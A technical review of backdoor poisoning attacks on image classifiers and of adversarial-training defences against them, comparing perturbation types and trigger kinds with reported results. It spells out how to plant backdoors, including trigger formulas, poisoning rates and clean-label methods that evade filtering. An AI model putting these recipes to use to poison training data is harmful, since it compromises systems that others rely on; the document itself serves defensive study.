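# Combining adversarial perturbation types to defend against different kinds of backdoor trigger

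## Backdoor triggers, adversarial training and types of perturbation

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned association between a particular change to the input, called the trigger, and an output chosen by an attacker. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs about as well as any other classifier, but when a photograph carries the trigger, it returns the attacker's label (the target class) whatever the photograph shows. Attackers can plant backdoors because few users of a network control everything that went into it. Developers collect training images from the web, pay cloud services to train their networks, or download networks that strangers have trained.

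One family of defences uses adversarial training, a technique developed for a different weakness of neural networks. The defender makes the small change to each training image that most confuses the network, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. A network that has learned to ignore such changes may also ignore the trigger. But there are several kinds of small change, such as changing pixel values slightly or moving pixels around, and several kinds of trigger, and a network that ignores one kind of change can remain sensitive to another.

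### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied a random sample of the training images, stamped a small pattern on each copy, gave the copies the labels they wanted the trigger to produce, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. They first tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where one of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and no more than 0.09% of triggered digits escaped the attacker's label. On American street signs, they used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified 90% of the stop signs with this trigger as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop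 sign with a Post-it note stuck to it. Testing such a network on held-out clean images does not reveal the backdoor, since those images do not contain the trigger.

A backdoor attack can work with very few poisoned images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and needed to poison about 75 of the 50,000 training images (0.15%). *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) added 57 faces with the same purple sunglasses drawn on them to a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 images. The trained network then identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the person the attacker had picked.

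These attacks all use dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the label as well as the image. The false label helps the network learn the trigger. A horse labelled "bird" conflicts with thousands of horses labelled "horse", and only the trigger separates the two groups, so the network has to use it to fit the data. The false label also makes the attack easier to detect. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each label fitted. The 300 or so worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled.

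In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so a person checking the labels finds no errors. But the network can recognise a correctly labelled bird by its wings and beak, so it has little need to learn the trigger. When Turner and colleagues restricted the standard attack to target-class images, it failed for nine of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the class poisoned. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, made clean-label poisoning work on handwritten digits, but they had to corrupt at least a fifth of the target class, whereas earlier dirty-label attacks had worked with 1 to 4% of samples corrupted.

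The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues first makes target-class images harder for a network to recognise, either by adding a small adversarial perturbation or by using a generative model to shift them slightly towards another class. A person still sees the right object. The attacker then stamps a patch in all four corners, so that random cropping and flipping during training cannot remove it. The network learns to rely on the patch because the rest of the image is now a poor guide to the label.

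### The trigger formulas

In what follows, x is the clean image as an array of pixel values, x̃ is the triggered image, and t is a picture that the attacker supplies. A patch trigger, the kind in *BadNets*, has the formula

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Inside the patch the original pixels disappear, and outside it nothing changes. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, use a 3-by-3 checkerboard, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. That is less than 1% of the picture, but any of those nine pixels may go from black to white.

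A blended trigger spreads the change over the whole image:

x̃ = (1 − a)x + a·t

Here a is the blend ratio, a number between 0 and 1. This is the patch formula with the mask set to a everywhere. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a picture of random noise for t, and they reached a success rate above 80% with 115 poisoned images. Each pixel value changes by a(t − x), so a blend ratio of 0.1 changes no value by more than a tenth of its range. The attacker can also use a low ratio for the training images, which somebody might inspect, and a higher one for the test image, because success rises with the ratio used at test time.

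Barni and colleagues add a wave. For a pixel in row i and column j of an image w columns wide, their trigger is

x̃(i, j) = x(i, j) + Δ sin(2πjf/w)

The added value depends only on the column, so the trigger appears as faint vertical stripes. For traffic signs, its inventors set the amplitude Δ to 20, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the frequency f to 6. Later papers call this trigger SIG or SIN. The inventors planted it with clean labels, and they also made the attack more successful by raising the trigger's strength at test time. In their digit experiments, they used a gradual left-to-right brightening instead of the wave and poisoned a fifth of the 4s at strength 30. The network then classified 23% of the other digits as 4 at test strength 30, and 44% at test strength 80.

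Warping adds no picture at all. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the trigger as

x̃ = W(x, M)

where M is a displacement field that assigns each pixel a small shift, and W fills each pixel with the value found at the shifted position, interpolating between neighbours. To build M they draw random shifts on a coarse grid of 4 by 4 control points, divide them by their average size, multiply by a strength of 0.5, interpolate smoothly up to the full image, and clip any shift that would reach past the border. The attacker keeps the same M for every image. In a test with human inspectors, people took 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones, against 8.7% of the patched images and 1.4% of the blended ones.

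Networks trained on these images alone tended to learn pixel-level traces of the interpolation instead of the warp M, so Nguyen and Tran add a "noise mode". In the training set, 10% of the images have the warp and the target label, and another 20% have M plus random noise and keep their correct labels. This forces the network to respond to M specifically.

The blended, wave and warping triggers all cover the whole image but alter it in different ways. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes triggers that replace pixels (the patch) from those that add to them (the blend and the wave), and treats warping as a separate class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also covers natural objects used as triggers and triggers that a second network computes separately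 for each image.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary networks, with no backdoor in them, make mistakes on adversarial examples. These are images with a small change that someone has computed specifically to produce a wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against them as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′; θ), yᵢ) ]

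The network f has weights θ, yᵢ is the label of training image xᵢ, and the loss ℓ is large when the network gives that label a low probability. The perturbation set B(xᵢ) contains all the altered versions of xᵢ allowed in the defender's training, and a number called the budget limits its size. The inner maximisation searches for the altered version with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that version. In a poisoned training set, some of the yᵢ are the attacker's false labels, which enter the formula in the same way as the true ones.

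Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for the simplest perturbation set works like this:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
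3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in that direction.
4. If the result has left the perturbation set, move it back to the nearest point inside (the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the altered image.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 and let each pixel value move at most 8 from its original value, on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 100 can then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 97 and the gradient is positive at every step, it rises by 2 per step to 107, reaches the limit of 108 on the sixth step and stays there.

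PGD can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case that gradients can find, though it does not rule out isolated points with a higher loss. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

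### Four perturbation sets

Only the B(x) term in the training objective depends on the type of perturbation the defender chooses. Gao and colleagues compare four types, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The budgets are in different units, so their sizes cannot be compared directly between rows.

| Perturbation set | Condition on the altered image x′ | Budgets tried by Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
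| L-infinity | No single pixel value differs from the original by more than the budget | 4/255 to 16/255 |
| L2 | The square root of the summed squared differences stays within the budget | 64/255 to 512/255 |
| Spatial | x′ is the original with its pixels moved, and the budget limits the movement | 0.025 to 0.1 |
| Perceptual | A network's internal activations on x′ and on the original differ by no more than the budget | 0.1 to 0.5 |

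An L-infinity perturbation can change every pixel in an image, each by a different amount up to a small limit. It can reproduce any blended trigger faint enough to stay within that limit, which at 8/255 means a blend ratio of about 0.03. It cannot reproduce even a small black-and-white checkerboard, because that requires large changes to a few pixels.

The L2 set limits the total size of a perturbation but not how it is spread across the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, three for each pixel. The largest L2 budget in the table, about 2, allows a change of 8/255 in every value, or a change from 0 to 1 in four of them. A 3-by-3 patch that alters its 27 values by half their range has an L2 size of about 2.6, and the stripes of Barni and colleagues have one of about 3.1 on an image of this size, so both exceed the budget. (The condition that the trigger's own change lies inside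 the perturbation set is called containment, and it matters for repair methods.) L2 perturbations can therefore be more local than L-infinity ones, but at these budgets they cannot reproduce a typical patch in full.

Spatial perturbations leave pixel values alone and move the pixels. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, give each pixel position (u, v) its own shift and set

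x′(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

where a weighted average of the four nearest pixels supplies the value if the shifted position falls between them. They point out that moving a whole picture by one pixel produces a large L2 distance although the picture looks the same. So the spatial set reaches images that the L-infinity and L2 sets miss. It can bend outlines and smear a small high-contrast pattern into its surroundings. It cannot bring in a colour that is not already nearby, and in a patch of even blue sky it does nothing at all.

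Xiao and colleagues set no hard limit on the shifts, and instead add a penalty when neighbouring pixels move differently. Adversarial training is easier to state with a hard limit, and *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) and *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) both bound the displacement field directly. If Gao and colleagues measure displacement in the usual coordinates, which run from −1 to 1 across the image, their smallest budget of 0.025 is about 0.4 of a pixel. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* also reports that these attacks tend to shuffle pixels locally within a few regions and do not deform the shape of the whole object, whatever the weight on the smoothness penalty. A spatial perturbation is therefore quite different from the smooth warp in *WaNet*, although both move pixels.

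The perceptual set comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, who wanted to cover every change that a person would not notice. No formula for human perception exists, so they use a stand-in called LPIPS. It runs both images through a neural network, collects the activations at every layer, rescales them so that no layer dominates through sheer size, and strings them into one long vector φ. The distance between the images is then

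d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The perturbation can be any mix of slight recolouring, small warps and faint noise that stays within the budget. Visible changes exceed the budget, and Laidlaw and colleagues count adversarial patches among them. The search is also harder than for the other sets, because a neural network computes the distance and there is no simple way to project a perturbation back within the budget. One of their methods skips the projection and subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the distance exceeds the budget.

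Either a separate network or the network being trained can measure the distance. Gao and colleagues used the network being trained, an approach Laidlaw and colleagues call self-bounded. This choice may matter with poisoned data because, as the network learns the trigger, its activations on triggered and clean images can diverge. The trigger may then count as a large change even where a person would hardly see it.

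### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a backdoored or defended network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class. If a network labels 9,400 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. Suppose the backdoor's target class is "bird". The tester adds the trigger to the 9,000 images that do not show birds, and the network labels 8,820 of them as birds, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. A defender wants to keep clean accuracy high while reducing the ASR to nearly zero.

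The tester in this example left the birds out of the ASR, as Turner and colleagues do in their definition. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues does not exclude them, which matters when the ASR is low. If the birds counted, a network with no backdoor that recognises 940 of the 1,000 birds, with or without the trigger, would have an ASR of at least 9.4%. A low ASR also doesn't mean that the network classifies triggered images correctly. It may call a triggered horse a ship, in which case the attack has failed but the user still gets a wrong answer. Judging a network therefore requires both ASR and clean accuracy, since a network that calls everything a ship has an ASR of 0% but a clean accuracy of 10%.

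### What the defender knows

A defender can try to train a clean network on data that may contain poison, or try to remove a backdoor from a network that already has one. Gao and colleagues work in the first setting, which requires no trusted images. Researchers call the removal of an existing backdoor purification or mitigation. Dunnett and colleagues assume that a defender doing this has the network's weights and a small set of clean images, but no examples of triggered images.

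An attacker who only supplies data cannot choose how the training runs, while one who delivers a finished network can do anything during training. Dunnett and colleagues list the patch, blended and wave triggers as data-poisoning attacks and *WaNet* as an attack by a party that controls training. If the defender runs the training in an experiment with *WaNet*, the attacker may therefore have less control than the attack was designed for, depending on whether the poisoned data includes the noise-mode images.

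The defender does not know the trigger in either case. A defender who knew it was a checkerboard in the corner could crop the corner or search the training set for the pattern, and would not need adversarial training. Without that knowledge, the defender has to guess what kind of change the attacker made and choose the perturbation set and budget before training. A defender who expects a patch may train against moved pixels when the trigger is a blended cartoon. Raising the budget covers more changes of only one kind, since an L-infinity budget would have to be very large to include a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge. Training against two or more kinds of perturbation together makes the defense less dependent on the guess.

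## The 2020 finding that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Adversarial training on poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. On all three datasets they tried, the adversarially trained network learned the backdoor more reliably. Gao and colleagues later found that the effect depends on the perturbation budget and the kind of trigger, but the 2020 result still shows that a network can resist small changes to its input and respond to a trigger.

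### The experiment

Weng and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained against L-infinity perturbations found with PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale for MNIST and 8 on a 0 to 255 scale for the other two. They deliberately used a weak attack. They pasted a small patch, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet, into the bottom right corner of images from the target class and left the labels unchanged. They did not perturb the images to make them harder to recognise, because this could have interfered with the adversarial training they wanted to study.

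They give the poisoning rate as 5% of the training images, which in CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. (One ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so half a class there is about 0.05% of the whole.)

After ordinary training, the attack's small patch mostly failed on MNIST and ImageNet, as clean-label patches tend to. Adversarial training raised the ASR from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. It also made the networks more robust to PGD, as intended. They correctly classified 93.4% of perturbed test images on MNIST, 48.9% on CIFAR-10 and 18.4% on ImageNet, while the ordinary networks classified almost none correctly. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points on MNIST, from 90% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.4% to 55.5% on ImageNet.

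The result held when Weng and colleagues doubled the width of the networks or replaced the L-infinity budget with an L2 one. Weaker adversarial training strengthened the backdoor less. Halving the MNIST budget lowered the ASR to 37.7%, and using a one-step attack instead of PGD raised the ImageNet ASR to only 18.8%.

Weng and colleagues also tried interval bound propagation, which computes upper and lower bounds on every activation over the whole perturbation set instead of searching for bad perturbations. It trains the network so that these bounds guarantee the right label. On MNIST, the ASR rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the network used for this test had already learned the backdoor almost perfectly with ordinary training, so they reduced the poisoned share to 0.5% of the images. The ASR then rose from 81.8% to 100%, while clean accuracy dropped from 88.7% to 50.8%. The stronger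 backdoor is therefore not a side effect of PGD failing to find the worst perturbations.

### Smaller, moved and less visible triggers

If adversarial training makes a network more receptive to triggers, an attacker can use a less obvious one. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary training and after adversarial training, all with clean labels.

| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
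|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed corner | 17.2% → 67.2% | 64.1% → 99.9% | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| Patch in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| One pixel (7 by 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Watermark | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
| Blue channel set to zero in one region | not applicable | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |
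| Fixed patch, poisoning rate cut from 5% to 1% | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |

One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that an attacker is unlikely to control half of a class. The last row, at the 1% rate, is the most realistic because the attacker controls only a tenth of the class. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two kinds of training is even wider at this rate.

Every attack in the table uses clean labels. With dirty labels, adversarial training could raise the ASR only slightly, because the same kind of patch already reaches 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet under ordinary training.

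### Why the network might prefer the trigger

Photographs contain cues, such as fine texture, that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. An ordinary network uses these cues. During adversarial training, PGD keeps disrupting them, so the network has to find cues that survive. A high-contrast patch is almost unaffected by a change of 8 levels in 255, and in the poisoned data it appears only on target-class images. Weng and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network picks up the trigger because the trigger is a robust feature strongly linked to the target label. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues relies on the same effect, but there the attacker has to perturb the target-class images in advance, whereas here the defender perturbs them during adversarial training.

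The direct evidence for this account is thin. It consists of saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction, for one ImageNet photograph with and without the trigger. The adversarially trained network's maps more closely match what a person would look at. One NeurIPS reviewer called the explanation too weak for this reason and asked for a more formal analysis.

The blue-channel trigger fits the explanation badly. Removing the blue from a small region leaves no conspicuous object for the network to learn, and Weng and colleagues themselves class the trigger as a non-robust feature. Adversarial training should then have taught the network to ignore it, along with other non-robust features, but the trigger's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 more than doubled.

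Much of the misfit goes away if "robust" means that a change is too large for the allowed perturbations to undo, rather than that a person would notice it. A pixel with a blue value of 120 drops to 0 under this trigger, and an L-infinity perturbation of 8 can only bring it back up to 8. A single altered pixel is also hard to see, but the change is far too large for the training to undo.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) later tested a trigger that is itself a type of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 networks much more accurate under PGD attack but did not lower the ASR. This result is hard to reconcile with the reading based on visibility. It is also hard to reconcile with the one based on size, unless the trigger exceeded the training budget.

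The NeurIPS meta-review of the 2020 paper proposed the narrower claim that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones and therefore tend to pick up triggers placed on correctly labelled images. Two results from Weng and colleagues favour this claim, because neither fits a general trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness. They tested feature-denoising layers, which are meant to make a network resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, these layers alone raised the ASR from 64.1% to 99.6%, while accuracy under PGD attack stayed at zero. On MNIST, the layers combined with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under attack and an ASR of only 20.8%, slightly above the ordinary network's 17.2%.

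Researchers still classify triggers in opposite ways. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) cites the trade-off but describes triggers as a special case of non-robust features, meaning superficial correlations in the training data. It also points out that work linking adversarial examples to backdoors has been limited to convolutional networks, an older kind of image classifier. All the networks in the 2020 experiments were of this kind.

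Adversarial training can also work against a backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) poisoned MNIST with dirty labels and trained adversarially at several poisoning rates. The adversarial loss on the training set rose with the poisoning rate, and the networks that reached a low loss resisted the backdoor. Their theory assumes that the trigger falls within the perturbation set and that the defender knows this set. Under that assumption, the network must label every allowed alteration of a clean "3" as 3, including the triggered one, but must also give the poisoned copy of the same digit the attacker's label. It cannot do both, so the loss stays high, which gives the defender a warning sign. A high-contrast patch on a CIFAR-10 image far exceeds an L-infinity budget of 8, so the network can meet both requirements.

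### Effects on filtering and on trigger reversal

Weng and colleagues tested two filters meant to remove poisoned images before the final network is trained. Both first train a network on all the data and record its internal activations for the images labelled as the target class. Spectral signatures then removes the images whose activations lie furthest from the class average. Activation clustering splits the images into two groups by their activations and removes the suspicious group.

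Both did much worse against the clean-label patch with adversarial training than against a dirty-label patch with ordinary training. Weng and colleagues report that activation clustering on CIFAR-10 cut the ASR from 100% to 0.7% in the dirty-label case, but only from 99.9% to 97.5% in the clean-label case. On ImageNet, spectral signatures cut it from 98.1% to 0.1% and from 65.4% to 58.7% respectively. (On CIFAR-10 spectral signatures left the ASR above 97% in both cases.)

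In the clean-label CIFAR-10 runs, the filters in effect removed images at random. When half of the target class was poisoned, 50.1% of the images that spectral signatures removed were poisoned. When 10% and 5% of the class was poisoned, the figures were 10.6% and 5.2%. Activation clustering did no better. On ImageNet, it lowered the ASR from 65.4% to 11.9%, but it removed so many clean images that the network correctly classified only 8% of the target class, down from 38%.

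This comparison changes both the labels and the training method, so it cannot show which change defeats the filters. Clean labels alone may be enough, because an image of a bird with a patch in the corner still shows a bird, and its activations should resemble those of other bird images however the network was trained.

Neural Cleanse, a trigger-reversal defense, instead worked better after adversarial training when the trigger was complex. The defender searches the trained network for patterns that push images into a given class, then fine-tunes the network on images that carry these patterns with labels from all classes, so that the patterns no longer predict any class. The method has trouble with complicated triggers because the search fails to recover them. With a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues found that the repair left an ASR of 39.3% after ordinary training and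 1.2% after adversarial training. On ImageNet the figures were 39.8% and 4.0%. With simple patches, the repair reduced the ASR to 2.3% or less after either kind of training. Here too, the labels differed between the ordinary and adversarial training cases, but there is some evidence that adversarial training contributed to the improvement, because the search on the adversarially trained network produced a pattern that partly resembled the real watermark.

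### Defences against both threats

Weng and colleagues suggested adversarial training followed by trigger reversal as a quick way to resist adversarial examples and backdoors together. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, instead filter the data in a way that takes advantage of the problem. If the dangerous triggers are those that small perturbations cannot overcome, then small perturbations can find them. Their method, A-ABL, has three stages:

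1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way for 20 epochs (passes through the data), so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Attack every training image with an L-infinity perturbation of at most 2/255. Most clean images change class easily, while images with a strong trigger keep the target label. Discard the images that resist, using a threshold that the method sets from the distribution of losses.
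3. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, with ordinary L-infinity adversarial training at a budget of 8/255.

Zhao and Wressnegger planted seven triggers, each in a separate network. All used dirty labels except the label-consistent patch. For CIFAR-10, the table shows how much poison remained after stage 2 and compares the final attack success rate (ASR) with that of adversarial training on the unfiltered data. Poison initially made up 10% of the data, or 5% for the label-consistent attack.

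| Trigger | Poison left after filtering | ASR, adversarial training only | ASR, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 0.13% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Patch (Trojan attack) | 0.06% | 100% | 1.44% |
| Label-consistent patch | 0.00% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Input-aware (varies with the image) | 0.32% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended | 10.04% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| Sample-specific, whole-image (SSBA) | 10.49% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
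| Warping (*WaNet*) | 11.52% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

The filter removes almost all the patch triggers but none of the whole-image triggers, which adversarial training suppresses. The input-aware trigger needs both stages. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained on the filtered data in the ordinary way, even the 0.32% of poison that survived the filter gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.93%. The highest ASR with A-ABL was 3.27% on German traffic signs and 5.27% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

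Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 80% and 84%, about the same as with adversarial training alone. Four defences aimed only at backdoors averaged 88% to 91%, but each left at least one trigger with an ASR above 50%. A-ABL did worst when warped images made up 20% of the training set and the attacker had altered 60% of it in total, including the noise-mode images. The ASR was then 14.28%, and clean accuracy fell to 72.17%.

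Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a network that already has the backdoor. When they computed adversarial examples against such a network without aiming at any class, it assigned more than 40% of them to the backdoor's target class, whereas those computed against a clean network were spread about evenly across the classes. The perturbed images also produced internal activations similar to those of triggered images. Fine-tuning the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels therefore works somewhat like fine-tuning on correctly labeled triggered images, and breaks the association between the trigger and the target class.

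Their Progressive Unified Defence does this repeatedly on a small set of images that may itself contain poison. Each round fine-tunes the network on adversarial examples, then on unperturbed images to recover accuracy, and averages the result with the networks from earlier rounds. It discards images that the repaired and original networks classify differently, or that a statistical filter flags, and trains the network to unlearn those images' labels. As the backdoor fades, the adversarial examples stop moving towards the target class and the procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training.

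Niu and colleagues planted five triggers in separate CIFAR-10 networks, each with an ASR of about 99% or more, and repaired the networks with a tenth of the poisoned training data. The ASR fell to 1.44% for the patch, 0.55% for the blended trigger, 0.31% for the wave, 0.53% for an input-aware trigger and 0.76% for warping, with clean accuracy between 92% and 94%. On traffic signs and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was at most 1.52% for every trigger. Adversarial training probably doesn't strengthen the backdoor here because so few images still pair the trigger with the target label. Of the 500 poisoned images in the repair set, the defence removed 499 for the patch and all 500 for the blended trigger and the wave.

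The evidence on adversarial examples is less convincing. Niu and colleagues report 76.1% accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10, close to the 77.5% for standard adversarial training, but only 59.4% for the network they repaired after the blended attack. Zhao and Wressnegger measured about 46% for adversarially trained networks of similar size, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, so Niu and colleagues probably used a weaker PGD attack.

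## Training with one kind of patch and facing another

Since L-infinity adversarial training leaves patch triggers in place, a defender worried about patches can train on patches instead. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues compared three kinds of training patch: squares of random noise, squares optimised to confuse the network, and squares cut from other training images. The results differed widely between the three and also depended on what the attacker's patch looked like.

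### Making poison during training

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for altered images at test time. Geiping and colleagues adapt it to altered images in the training data. The defender repeatedly runs a small poisoning attack on the network during training and teaches the network to ignore it:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels and split it at random. One part stands in for poisoned training data, and the other for the test images that an attacker would want the network to misclassify.
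2. Craft surrogate poisons by altering images as an attacker would. For a backdoor, this means adding a patch.
3. Keep the true labels on the altered images.
4. Put the two parts back together, update the weights on the whole batch, and draw the next one.

The surrogate patches appear on images of every class, so they do not help the network predict the label, and it has to use the rest of the image to reduce its loss. The defence works if the network also learns to ignore the attacker's patch, which it has never seen on correctly labelled images of other classes. "True label" here must mean the label in the dataset, which may be false for a poisoned image.

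### The patch experiment

Geiping and colleagues placed a 4-by-4 trigger on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The trigger was either a noisy checkerboard or a logo, and they tested the two in separate networks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of training patch.

| Patches used in training | Checkerboard trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% |
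| Random noise | 29.77% | 66.06% |
| Optimised against the network | 62.70% | 79.86% |
| Cut from other images | 25.80% | 25.62% |

The undefended rates are similar to the 64.1% that Weng and colleagues measured for a clean-label patch at the same poisoning rate, and well below the 100% they reached with dirty labels. This attack therefore probably used clean labels too.

Random noise lowered the ASR by 40 points for the checkerboard but by only 14 for the logo. Both triggers cover 16 pixels, so the difference must come from their content. A plausible explanation is that neighbouring pixels in a noisy checkerboard differ sharply, as they do in random noise, while a logo has solid areas and clean edges, which are common in photographs but almost never appear in noise. Two triggers are not enough to confirm this, but they show that a defence can work against one patch and mostly fail against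 another of the same size. Testing only the checkerboard would have made noise look almost as effective as patches from other images.

Even the best defence in the table let the attack succeed about a quarter of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger's filtering method left an attack success rate of about 1% for patches, although they tested it mainly with dirty labels.

### Why the worst patch is hard to find

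The optimised patches did surprisingly badly. The trigger is itself a 4-by-4 patch, so it is in the set the defender searches. Once the network has learned the backdoor, adding the trigger to a picture of a horse raises the loss sharply. A perfect search would find the trigger or a patch at least as harmful, and training on images with that patch and their true labels would weaken the backdoor.

But Geiping and colleagues used only five search steps of size 0.01, at a random location. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each step changes a value by at most 0.01, the search can change it by at most 0.05, which is far too little to turn an arbitrary square into a logo.

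Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the full search problem as

max over m and δ of ℓ(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ; θ), y)

where the mask m fixes the patch's location and δ holds its content. The gradient shows how to change the content at the current location, but it does not directly show where to move the mask, which jumps by whole pixels. A 4-by-4 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 29 × 29 = 841 positions, and the best content may be different in each.

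An L-infinity search is easier than a patch search because every pixel can change, so there is no location to choose. Its perturbation set is also convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Averaging two images with patches in opposite corners gives an image with two half-transparent patches, which the patch set does not allow. An L-infinity search also stays close to the original image, where the gradient is a reasonable guide, while a patch pixel may have to go all the way from black to white.

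The most direct way to place the patch is to run PGD at every position and keep the result with the highest loss. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, considered this too slow. They slide a grey rectangle over the image, keep the position with the highest loss, and then optimise the patch's content there with 30 or 50 PGD steps. Rao and colleagues instead start at a random position and, after each content step, test whether moving the patch two pixels in some direction raises the loss.

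The measured error rate depends heavily on the number of attack steps. When Rao and colleagues attacked a network they had trained on 8-by-8 patches in random positions, its error rate was 16.4% with 10 steps, 18.1% with 100 and 57.2% with 1,000. Using computation to search for the patch's location during training can even be counterproductive. When they limited each training attack to 50 forward passes through the network, using 50 steps to optimize the patch's content at a random location gave an error rate of 35.7% under their strongest attack, compared with 56.5% for ten content steps and a full location search.

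Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found a similar problem with perturbations that change a few scattered pixels. A network trained against a one-step attack classified 90.4% of images correctly under that attack and none under a stronger one. Training against a twenty-step attack raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 36.2%. They attribute the failure to the one-step attack choosing the wrong pixels, not to the size of its changes.

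Their analysis also suggests why training is unstable. A slight change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, so the gradient used to update the weights jumps. Under their smoothness assumptions, the gradients at weights θ₁ and θ₂ differ by at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B

where B does not shrink as the weights get closer, and grows with the distance between the two worst perturbations. For 4-by-4 colour patches in different places, this distance can reach √96, or about 9.8, measured in L2. For two L-infinity perturbations with a budget of 8/255, it is at most about 3.5.

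A weak search explains why the optimised patches missed the trigger, but not why they did worse than random noise. Noise may have done better because it varies more than the patterns found by repeated searches against the same network.

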